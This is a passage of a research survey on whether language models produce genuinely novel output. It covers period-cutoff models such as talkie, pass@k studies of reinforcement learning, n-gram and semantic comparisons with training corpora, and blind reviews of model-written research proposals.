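These experiments also show that a picture can be new relative to the training data and still be predictable. Someone could have predicted what the first network would produce by training another network on the other half of the photographs. Kamb and Ganguli predicted much of what their networks produced without running them. People usually establish that a picture is original by comparing it with the training data, which would not reveal that it was predictable.

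### Language models that stop at a given year

A more ambitious experiment would train a language model only on text from before a discovery and test whether it could make that discovery. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could independently discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They suggest similar tests with Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and the 1942 patent for xerography, the basis of photocopying. If a model succeeded, its idea would go beyond both its training data and what people knew at the cutoff date, and the experimenters would already know that the idea was good.

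A modern model told to ignore everything since 1911 is not a substitute for one trained only on earlier text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) finds that current models do not write convincingly as people of an earlier period when prompted to, and that training only on period text is the one method guaranteed to avoid anachronism.

Several groups have built such models. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduced TypewriterLM and compared it with others on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, where guessing gets about 25 per cent right.

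| Model | Weights | Training text | Easy science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1800–1875 | 30% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.3 billion | 1837–1899 | 34% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | up to 1900 | 37% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1700–1913 | 43% |
| talkie | 13 billion | up to 1930 | 56% |
| GPT-2 XL, for comparison | 1.6 billion | up to 2019 | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B, for comparison | 4 billion | up to 2025 | 77% |

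There is no decisive result on whether models trained on old text can make later discoveries. The announcement of talkie proposes the test but does not report an attempt. One obstacle is that the models are weak. A model that gets nearly half of a set of school science questions wrong would be expected to fail to discover general relativity, so its failure would be little evidence of what training on old text can achieve in principle. The models are weak partly because computers have to transcribe the old text from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on standard machine transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human ones. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70 per cent. They estimate that they could collect more than a trillion words and word pieces of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

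The closest thing to a positive result concerns computer programming. Levine and colleagues took models trained on text from before 1931, showed them a few examples of Python code, and gave them 100 attempts at each of a set of new problems. These models did far worse than models trained on the web, though the larger pre-1931 models solved more problems than the smaller ones. Every correct solution was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, talkie received a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed the plus sign to a minus. Genuine pre-1931 text could not have contained a Python program, but the model was given the encoder, and the idea of undoing addition by subtraction is very old.

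### Text from after the cutoff

Testing a model on discoveries made after its training cutoff is less reliable if later text gets into the training data. The training text for the language model talkie was supposed to end in 1930, but when someone asked who was president of the United States in 1936, its answer included Franklin Roosevelt and several New Deal laws. It could also produce some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The team had used a program to filter out documents with telltale modern phrases, but some later documents got through.

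Later text can enter the training data when a library records the wrong date for a book, or when a reprint includes a modern introduction and footnotes. Newer transcription software, which uses AI models, sometimes inserts modern facts into the old pages it copies. The most recent material often enters after the main training, when developers teach the model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used two versions of Claude for this, one to grade talkie's answers and one to converse with it, and an earlier version of talkie wrote in the style of web lists after this training. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by accepting a training answer only if its words came from a single passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude still wrote the questions for the first thousand answers, and people checked them for modern knowledge.

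Researchers check a cutoff by applying the training penalty to descriptions of historical events. The penalty is higher for text the model rates as less probable. For talkie, it rises for events after 1930, especially in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. Luo and colleagues report a similar rise after the cutoff for other historical models, while the penalty for a modern Llama model stays fairly flat. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which introduces a model of classical Chinese with an 1840 cutoff, finds that the penalty can also rise in models of older text that have no such cutoff, including one trained on a collection that contained the chronicle used in the test. Descriptions of later events may use less familiar vocabulary. A rise also doesn't rule out a few leaked pages, and a few pages about relativity would be enough to spoil the experiment.

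Models aimed at the physics of the early twentieth century already exist. According to its model card, *GPT-1905* trained on about 40 billion words and word pieces from before 1905. These cover Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity. A related model, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, received further training with rewards for reasoning about physics. If it produced something like relativity, the rewards might have guided it there, because their designers knew what physicists had gone on to discover.

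The same difficulty affects the questions. Asking a model whether a person in a falling lift would feel any weight reveals the idea that started Einstein on general relativity. A request to improve the theory of gravity reveals very little, but it is so vague that it could produce thousands of vague answers, and someone who already knows relativity would have to decide which of them counts. None of these projects has yet published a procedure for deciding this.

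## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects existing ones

Reinforcement learning can lead a language model to a new strategy, or make it use a strategy it had already learned from text more often. A network that starts self-play with random weights has no strategies to select from, but a language model has many before its first reward. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about how much of a language model's improvement during reinforcement learning comes from new strategies. They compare the trained model with its own earlier abilities, so a strategy can count as new even if it is common in textbooks.

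One common training method, GRPO, gives a reason to suspect selection. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer a reward *r*, usually 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the words of each answer more or less likely in proportion to

*A* = (*r* − mean) / (standard deviation),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every *r* equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. A reward for the final result therefore has no effect until the model happens to succeed.

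### Counting attempts

Researchers find out what a model could already do by letting it try each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts therefore has a pass@1 of 1 per cent and a pass@256 of 92 per cent.

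Nobody knows *p* exactly, so researchers sample *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Suppose a model writes 10 answers, 2 of them correct, and *k* is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten answers, and 56 of them miss both correct ones. The estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53 per cent. Averaging over all the problems in a test gives the model's score.

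If training only makes rare successes more frequent, the base model should catch up with the trained model as *k*, the number of attempts per problem, grows. A trained model that has gained new strategies should keep its lead, unless the problems are so easy that both models eventually solve nearly all of them.

### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models solved more problems when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems,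 the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

They also trained a 7-billion-weight model themselves and tested it on 821 mathematics problems that they had kept out of training.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
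| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, an American school competition, in at least one attempt. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that models trained this way still reason within the limits of the base model. Training a model on answers written by a stronger one did extend those limits.

With so many attempts, some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems in a school mathematics test and for five of six in AIME, leaving out one unclear case. Lucky guessing therefore seems to explain little of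 the result, though the AIME sample is tiny. The base model's advantage did not hold on 500 easier problems, where its pass@256 was 96.2 per cent, compared with 97.2 per cent after 150 steps of training.

Several studies from 2026 also suggest that reinforcement learning selects existing abilities rather than adding new ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised the share of tasks Qwen3-14B solved in a single attempt by 2.1 points, but lowered the share it solved within 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

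The largest comparison, Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), covers 20 trained models. It divides each model's gain into three parts: finishing more answers within the length limit, getting more of the finished answers right, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. The trained models solved 144 physics problems that the starting models did not, but when Yang resampled them or read the solutions, only 3.5 per cent of these successes held up. However, all 20 were trained from models that already wrote out long reasoning, so any strategies the starting models had gained while learning to do that would count as existing abilities.

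Changing a few words in a model's answers can produce most of the gain from reinforcement learning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base work on 120 AIME problems, but let its trained version choose the next word wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4 per cent of positions. The base model's pass@1 rose from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, close to the trained model's 19.3. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" raised it to 13.2. This suggests that the base model could already carry out most of the steps and needed help choosing which to take. But a method that only strengthened the base model's existing tendencies gave no consistent gain on these problems, so training did more than make its most likely answers more frequent.

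### Problems the starting model could not solve

These tests used subjects that are well covered in base models' training data. Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a post about their own experiments, that the pessimistic conclusion holds only where the base model already has a decent pass@k. ProRL, a 2025 project that continued reinforcement learning for an unusually long time, reported gains beyond the base model. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) write in *RL Grokking Recipe* that these gains came on two-dimensional letter puzzles, which the base model did badly. Yang tested a later version, ProRL v2, and found that its whole gain in physics came from finishing more answers within its training limit of about 8,000 words and word pieces. That doesn't contradict the puzzle result, because Yang did not test the puzzles.

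Sun's group wanted a task that no model could have read about, so they turned a 2010 computer game into a new programming language. In the game, players build machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. A typical problem is to write a program that accepts a tape only if it contains a sequence such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B attempted each of the 100 test problems 128 times and solved none.

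Rewarding only complete solutions produced no improvement, as the GRPO formula predicts. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, and later switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1 per cent of programs were fully correct. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the model eventually solved all the test problems.

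The test problems came from the same family as the training problems, so the result shows that the model learned a method, but not how widely the model could apply it. In a separate task on simulating bouncing balls, trained models handled harder cases and combinations of known skills but did poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier test of mathematical reasoning, likewise found accuracy near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.

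In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) also controlled what the model had learned beforehand. They trained a small network from scratch to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time. For example, one rule turns *ae* into *c* and another turns *bc* into *a*, so *bae* becomes *bc* and then *a*. They then rewarded the network for shrinking long strings to a particular letter within a length limit. The limit was too short to solve the harder problems one rule at a time, and the network began to merge steps, for example by going directly from *bae* to *a*.

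On the two hardest levels, the original network solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. Training the network only to imitate its own successful answers worked less well, because an answer could reach the right letter despite containing an invalid step, and imitation copied that step too. GRPO also makes steps less likely if they are common in failed answers, which removed many of the invalid steps.

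The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, after teaching it to simplify logic circuits one component at a time. Each of four levels contained 40 circuits for which that route was too long. The model trained with rewards solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts, while its starting version rarely solved any in 1,024. It also learned to replace "X or (Y xor Y)" with X, a shortcut that no example had shown and no training problem had required. ("Y xor Y" is always false.)

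The length limit made the problems hard in both experiments, so the starting models might have solved many of them with longer answers. Still, the original network's training data contained no merged steps. In this report's terms, these steps are recombinations because each is a sequence of known rules. Merging also depended on how the earlier data was arranged. It never became common when that data contained just as many shrinking steps but fewer in a row.

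The starting point matters in ordinary language models too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied rewards directly to partly trained base models, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When the models had first imitated worked solutions to the same problems, rewards mainly raised pass@1. Yue and colleagues had suggested that models might learn more from tasks in which they act repeatedly and see the results. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested such tasks and found that the trained models stayed ahead of their base models as *k* increased.

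### Combining known skills

Researchers can test whether training mostly assembles known parts by teaching a model the parts and withholding the combinations. Yuan and colleagues taught a model functions that transform strings of letters. One function might reverse a string, and another might double its last letter. Rewarding the model for solving problems that combined two functions enabled it to apply pairs it had not seen combined, and then chains of more than two. The skill carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict the next word on the same data did not have these effects, and neither did rewarding it for applying single functions.

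*Composition-RL* (2026) linked ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one supplied a number needed in the next. The researchers trained some models on single problems and others on linked pairs, then tested all of them on chains of three.

| Weights | Correct after single problems | Correct after linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
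| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found similar reuse in a puzzle where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. After training, the model could solve puzzles with more numbers and with arrangements of operations it had not practised, although some deeply nested arrangements remained difficult.

Researchers disagree about whether rewards can teach a model to combine skills without earlier examples of combining them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), rewards helped a model progress from chains of two problems to chains of three to five only if it had previously imitated some two-part solutions. Without those examples, the model did not improve, even though it knew the separate skills. Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that Yuan's group started from a large pretrained model, which may have learned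 from ordinary text to combine operations, so rewards may have strengthened an existing tendency.

### The "aha moment"

The best-known claim that rewards produced a new strategy is about R1-Zero, a model described in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it from the base model V3 with rewards and no worked examples. Its answers grew longer and more accurate. At an intermediate stage, it stopped partway through a solution to write "That's an aha moment I can flag here" and then reconsidered its work (reproduced in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). The developers presented this as an ability that had emerged during training.

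Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics questions to V3, the base model for R1-Zero. V3 was already writing "Aha" and "wait" and starting again, in one case after writing that it was overthinking. R1-Zero did this more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it did.

They found another possible reason for the longer answers. GRPO divides the adjustment for each answer by the answer's length, so each word in a 2,000-word wrong answer gets half the penalty of each word in a 1,000-word wrong answer. This favours long wrong answers over short ones, even if the extra words don't help.

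Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many models. In OLMo-3, whose developers released its intermediate versions, the word was almost absent after the first stage of training. After a second stage that included written-out reasoning, it appeared about 4 times per thousand words and word pieces, and reinforcement learning later raised the rate from about 5 to nearly 13 per thousand. But in 17 of 18 training runs that started from base models without the word, it remained almost absent, while accuracy across the 18 runs rose by a median of 42.9 points. "Wait" therefore usually came from the training text, and models could improve greatly without it. A model might still check its work without writing "wait", so the word's frequency is weak evidence of where the checking itself came from.

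### What "already present" can mean

V3 had corrected itself often enough for Liu's group to notice in 500 answers. Other solutions are far rarer, but any string a language model can write has some probability, even a correct proof that no one has yet found. This is because the model gives every possible next word a score *s* and turns it into a probability proportional to exp(*s*), which is never exactly zero. (Many sampling programs, including the one Yue and colleagues used, exclude very unlikely words, so some strings become impossible in practice.) Saying that the base model "already had" a solution is therefore informative only alongside the number of attempts needed to find it.

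Suppose a base model solves one problem once in a thousand attempts and another once in 10³⁰. Three thousand attempts at the easier problem give a 95 per cent chance of success. The harder one would take about 30 trillion years on average, even at a billion attempts a second. On the scale of surprise used earlier, the two solutions measure about 10 bits and 100 bits. Such long odds arise easily, since a solution that requires 100 choices, each with an even chance of being right, has a probability of about one in 10³⁰. A hint that makes the solution a thousand times more likely reduces its surprise by about 10 bits. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed judging the difficulty of problems by the hints a solver needs.

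The number of attempts the base model needs to solve a problem depends on the combined probability of all correct answers, because any particular long answer is improbable. Yue and colleagues also argued that the trained model's answers to two AIME problems were as predictable to the base model, word for word, as the base model's own likelier answers. But a 1,000-word answer in which each word has a probability of 0.8 still has only about one chance in 10⁹⁷ of appearing exactly. Predictable wording therefore doesn't establish that the base model would find the solution in a reasonable time. Their pass@k results are better evidence that it would, though Yue and colleagues accept that an astronomically large *k* would make the test meaningless.

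Training can find a 100-bit solution, which the base model would produce about once in 10³⁰ attempts, without making that many attempts. Suppose the solution consists of ten decisions, each of which the base model gets right once in a thousand attempts. If training rewards only the complete solution, the model will almost never receive a reward. If training gives partial credit for each correct decision, the model needs about 1,000 attempts to find the first and, once it makes that one reliably, about 1,000 more to find the next, or roughly 10,000 in all. Each stage selects something the model already does occasionally, but the result is a solution the base model would practically never have produced. Partial credit worked in much this way for Sun's group, and practice on easier problems can have a similar effect.

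No experiment described here shows odds anywhere near as low as one in 10³⁰. Sun's group saw no success in 12,800 attempts by the starting model, which makes an average success rate above about one in 4,300 unlikely. Training involved far more attempts than that. At the group's standard setting of 768 programs per step, the 450 steps before the sudden improvement alone would have produced about 350,000 programs. But the trained model could then solve new problems of the same kind without repeating that search.

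## Generated text compared with the training corpus

Researchers can compare the text a language model generates with the corpus it was trained on by searching the corpus for passages with the same words or the same meaning. They need a copy of the corpus to do this, and few developers publish theirs.

### Counting unseen word sequences

The simplest method splits the text into n-grams (sequences of *n* consecutive words or word pieces) and looks up each one in the corpus. Suppose the corpus consists of "the cat sat on the mat" and "the dog slept on the old sofa", and a model writes "the cat slept on the old mat".

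| Length *n* | n-grams in the sentence | Not in the corpus | Share unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | none | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | "cat slept", "old mat" | 33% |
| 3 | 5 | "the cat slept", "cat slept on", "the old mat" | 60% |
| 4 | 4 | all except "slept on the old" | 75% |
| 5 | 3 | all | 100% |

At a length of five, the sentence counts as completely new, although it is obviously a recombination of the other two. Researchers usually report several lengths because the result depends so much on *n*.

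People reuse phrases too, so these percentages mean little without human text for comparison. In *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2023), McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues introduced RAVEN, a set of tests that cover both word sequences and sentence structure. They used it to compare text from four models, including OpenAI's GPT-2, with human text held back from each model's training. The models' text was much less novel than the human text in local structure, such as which word depends on which, but at least as novel in larger structure, such as the overall form of a sentence. The models still sometimes copied, including passages of over 1,000 words. GPT-2's new text was usually grammatical but fairly often had problems of meaning, such as contradicting itself.

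The largest corpus in that work was 40 gigabytes. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) extended the count to the Pile, a public corpus about 30 times larger, in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*. They built an index that finds matches of any length in time that does not depend on corpus size, and used it on text from the eight Pythia models, which other researchers had trained on the Pile.

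Merrill and his co-authors first tried to use documents held back from the Pile's training portion as the human-written comparison. But a quarter of those documents shared a run of 50 word pieces with the training portion, far more than chance would produce, so the corpus evidently contained many duplicates. They instead used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete.

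| Length | Unseen in text from the largest Pythia model | Unseen in later human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 5% |
| 10 | 93% | 98% |
| 100 | 99% | 100% |

The model's short sequences were slightly more novel than those in human text, and its long sequences were less novel. McCoy's group had found roughly the reverse. Merrill and colleagues suggest that their larger models and corpus may explain the difference. The choice of human text probably matters too, because Pythia's text looked more novel than the held-back Pile documents at every length.

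Many of the copied passages were harmless. One run of 64 word pieces came from the Apache software licence and occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. A programmer who includes that licence is supposed to copy it exactly.

Larger models copied more. For each word piece, the researchers found the longest sequence ending with that piece that also occurs in the corpus. For the cat sentence, these lengths are 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, an average of 2. The average length was 4.2 for the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million weights, and 6.2 for the largest, with 12 billion. It was 4.7 for the Reddit posts.

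Lowering the temperature also increased copying. At a temperature of 0.5, only 71 per cent of the largest model's 10-grams were absent from the training data. A lower temperature had made the chess networks stronger by removing blunders, but in prose it removes unusual wording. Copying probably increased because the model already assigns higher probability to sequences from its training data. For sequences longer than ten word pieces, its prediction loss on the last piece was about half as large if the whole sequence had occurred in the Pile.

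### Professional authors and the web

In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) measure how much of a text someone could assemble from snippets already on the web. They count the words that lie outside every matching snippet of at least *L* words. In the cat sentence with *L* = 3, the only such snippet is "slept on the old", which covers four of the seven words, so 43 per cent are unique. Their Creativity Index adds up these shares over a range of *L* values.

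The researchers compared established human writing with text from five models, including ChatGPT, by searching 900 million web documents for matches. They first removed documents that copied or quoted the human texts, since a famous speech would otherwise match itself. The index was higher for the human writing by 52 per cent for novels, 31 per cent for poems and 115 per cent for speeches, an average of 66 per cent. When close paraphrases also counted as matches, the gap for novels widened to 102.5 per cent. At least in fiction, the models' text therefore contained borrowing that exact matching had missed.

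The machine text also overlapped more with a small number of sources. Counting matches of five or more words, including paraphrases, the 50 best-matching web documents for each text could supply about 67 per cent of the words in machine text and 43 per cent in human text. Lu's group compares models to DJs who remix existing tracks, and skilled authors to composers. But the human text also overlapped substantially with existing documents, so the measurements show a difference of degree.

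Among the human books, *The Hunger Games* scored 35 per cent higher than *Twilight*, a bigger gap than the one between people and models in poetry. Lu and her co-authors chose accomplished writers and acknowledge that some human writing is mediocre and unoriginal. The results therefore do not show that an average person would outscore ChatGPT.

### New wording without a new idea

An unseen word sequence need not express a new idea, or any idea. "Mat the on old dog the sat" is gibberish, yet all of its word pairs are missing from the two-sentence corpus, compared with a third of the pairs in the sensible sentence about the cat. "A hound dozed upon an ancient couch" only restates the sentence about the dog, but it shares no word with the corpus, so 100 per cent of its word sequences are unseen at every length.

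*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the two kinds of novelty coincide. Twenty-six professional writers read passages from *New Yorker* fiction and passages that two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, wrote from summaries of the same stories. The writers rated individual expressions, and an expression counted as creative if it made sense by itself, fitted its context and seemed original. The researchers then used word sequences in the models' training corpora to calculate how improbable each expression was.

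The writers were more likely to judge improbable expressions creative, but about 91 per cent of their ratings of the most improbable quarter were negative. That figure partly reflects how rarely they judged any expression original (about 7 per cent of all those they rated). Better evidence against n-gram novelty as a measure of creativity is that a quarter of the expressions that at least one writer judged creative were less improbable than average. One example is "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which uses ordinary words in an ordinary order.

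For the two open models, more improbable expressions were also less likely to fit their context. This was not true of the human authors' text. A person usually has a reason in the story for choosing an unusual phrase, but a small model may produce one by mistake. In a later test, GPT-5 described someone speaking in "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The phrase was among the most improbable in the study, and a writer judged that it didn't fit.

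### Combining originality with quality

One remedy is to require a text to be good as well as unseen. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, score each output by the harmonic mean

novelty = 2 · *o* · *q* / (*o* + *q*),

where *o* is the fraction of its n-grams that do not appear in the training data and *q* is a quality score between 0 and 1. Gibberish with *o* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.05 would get a respectable 0.5 from an ordinary average, but its harmonic mean is 0.095. An excellent poem copied almost word for word, with the two numbers reversed, gets the same 0.095. A decent and fairly original poem with 0.6 for both gets 0.6.

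The first version of the study, *Beyond Memorization* (2025), describes the procedure in detail. Models from the OLMo and Pythia families completed children's stories, wrote single lines of poetry to order, and explained how to solve physical problems with improvised tools. GPT-4o rated the quality, and its ratings correlated with people's at between 0.53 and 0.62. These are the results for two of the tasks, using sequences of five:

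| Task | Text | Quality | Unseen 5-grams | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry | Reference lines | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Poetry | OLMo-7B, base model | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Poetry | OLMo-7B after further training | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Improvised tools | Reference solutions | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Improvised tools | OLMo-7B, base model | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Improvised tools | OLMo-7B after further training | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

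The last column averages the scores of individual outputs, so it cannot be calculated from the other two. The further training, usually called post-training, teaches a base model to follow instructions and prefer answers that people like. It raised OLMo's scores well above those of the reference lines in poetry, where the requests resembled that training, but not above those of the reference solutions in tool use. The references are an uneven standard of human writing, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the whole collection used for the story task.

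The paper's final version added OLMo-2 and models of up to 32 billion weights. It reports that larger models and post-training reliably raised the novelty score, and attributes both gains to better quality. Replacing OLMo-7B with OLMo-2 7B, a better base model of the same size, raised the score by increasing originality instead. Because quality counts toward the score, a higher score need not mean that a model has gone further beyond its training data. If half of a model's n-grams are unseen and its quality doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, its novelty rises from 0.44 to 0.62, though its wording is no further from the corpus than before.

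Attempts to get more novelty out of a finished model had much smaller effects. Raising the temperature made OLMo-7B's word sequences steadily more original, but beyond some point the loss of quality outweighed the gain in originality. Padmakumar and colleagues also tried "denial prompting", in which GPT-4o lists the ideas in the model's answer, such as a plot turn or a reasoning step, and the next prompt tells the model not to use them. After three rounds, the poems and stories scored slightly higher, but the solutions to physical problems using improvised tools scored lower. This is perhaps because such problems have few workable solutions, and the prompts ruled out the ones the model could find.

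### Searching the corpus by meaning

The quality score deals with gibberish but still lets paraphrase through. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, search for passages with similar meanings instead. They rely on embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate network assigns to passages so that similar meanings get similar lists. The search has three stages:

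1. For each generated text, the program retrieves the 100 corpus passages with the most similar embeddings.
2. It cuts the generated text into pieces of a fixed length, from 50 to 500 word pieces, and a slower and more precise program compares each piece with the retrieved passages. Each piece keeps its highest similarity.
3. It divides that number by the median for human text that was not in the corpus.

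The result is

calibrated similarity = highest similarity found / median similarity of new human text.

If new human essays typically reach 0.60 and a model's piece reaches 0.75, the calibrated similarity is 0.75 / 0.60 = 1.25, so the model's piece is closer to the corpus than new human writing usually is. A value below 1 means the piece is further from the corpus than new human writing usually is. The third stage is necessary because short passages and passages on common subjects have close matches in the corpus whoever writes them.

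Davydov's group applied the method to the complete training corpora of SmolLM and SmolLM2, using models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights. They reported that the models draw on their training data over much longer stretches than n-gram studies had suggested. Similarity to the corpus was greatest when the models wrote without a prompt. When SmolLM continued a human document, its similarity was about 1, which means its text was no closer to the corpus than human writing was.

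Similarity to the corpus also varied systematically by subject. Correct solutions to school mathematics problems stayed close to the corpus, presumably because there are few ways to write them, while correct answers to general questions could be much further from it. The researchers counted only correct answers in these tests because wrong answers can easily be novel.

They also found that instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, increased novelty in meaning as well as changing the style. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the two versions of a model solved different problems. In mathematics, the larger SmolLM2 model got 394 answers right before tuning and 649 after, so the second group must include problems missing from the first.

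A more basic concern is that an answer may be far from the corpus because it is misleading, as one of the paper's examples suggests. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the base model answered that it "is not harmful", with a calibrated similarity of 4.88. The tuned model warned of a blockage in the digestive system and scored 0.51, which makes its answer far more novel. The reference answer says only that gum passes through. The automatic check accepted both answers, but the tuned model's is at best misleading.

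### Whether post-training makes text more original

Lu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer, lowered the Creativity Index by an average of 30 per cent across three pairs of models, including an OLMo model. Padmakumar and colleagues had reported the opposite effect in the first version of their paper, where OLMo's word sequences became more original after post-training.

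Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the choice of corpus may explain the difference. They searched the data their models had learned from, including the examples used in post-training, whereas Lu's group searched general web text. The studies also requested different kinds of writing. When close paraphrases count as matches, the fall in Lu's result shrinks to 9 per cent, which suggests that most of the loss was in wording. Training on people's preferences may push a model towards stock phrases while leaving it free to vary what it says with them. That would partly reconcile Lu's result with Davydov's, but nobody has run all three measures on the same texts.

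### Models whose corpus nobody can search

All the direct comparisons cover open models with at most 32 billion weights. The strongest current systems are far more capable, and their developers have not released the training data. Results from the smaller models may not carry over to these systems, especially since the studies have conflicting results on whether larger models produce more or less novel text.

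Researchers cannot simply substitute another corpus for the training corpus, because the share of text that counts as new depends on the size of the corpus searched. In Padmakumar's first version, 51 per cent of the 5-grams in the reference poems were missing from the Pile, but only 36 per cent of the 5-grams in the same poems were missing from Dolma, which is several times larger. A company's private corpus may be larger still, and researchers who leave it out of their search will count some copied text as new.

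Lu's group tried to get around this for GPT-4 by comparing its fiction with text generated by three other models trained on similar data. Human fiction scored 30 per cent higher. However, this shows only that GPT-4's fiction resembles the other models' text more than human fiction does, which could be true even if none of its phrases came from its training data. Saakyan's group instead had its writers judge passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The odds that an expression counted as creative were about half those for the *New Yorker* authors, but each model contributed only five passages. Readers can judge novelty without a corpus, but their judgments depend on what they already know.

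Even a complete corpus would not show whether a solution works. GPT-4o rated the improvised tools from their descriptions, and a plan can read well but fail in practice. Programs are easier to check, and talkie's Python decoder shows that an n-gram count is a poor measure of success. Talkie's corpus predates Python, so nearly every sequence in the decoder would count as unseen. If talkie had changed the plus sign to a multiplication sign instead of a minus sign, the program would have been useless but had the same n-gram score.

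## Research ideas and engineering solutions graded for novelty

When graders judge a model's ideas directly, they compare them with existing human knowledge, as far as the graders know it or can look it up.

### Blind review of research proposals

The best-known study of this kind is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, which Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto published in 2024. They had 49 researchers in natural language processing write one proposal each, on topics such as reducing factual errors in language models. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 researchers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them.

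The average novelty score was 4.84 for the human proposals and 5.64 for the model's. When Si chose the best of the model's proposals by hand, their average was 5.81. Reviewers rated the model's proposals slightly less feasible, at 6.34 against 6.61, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

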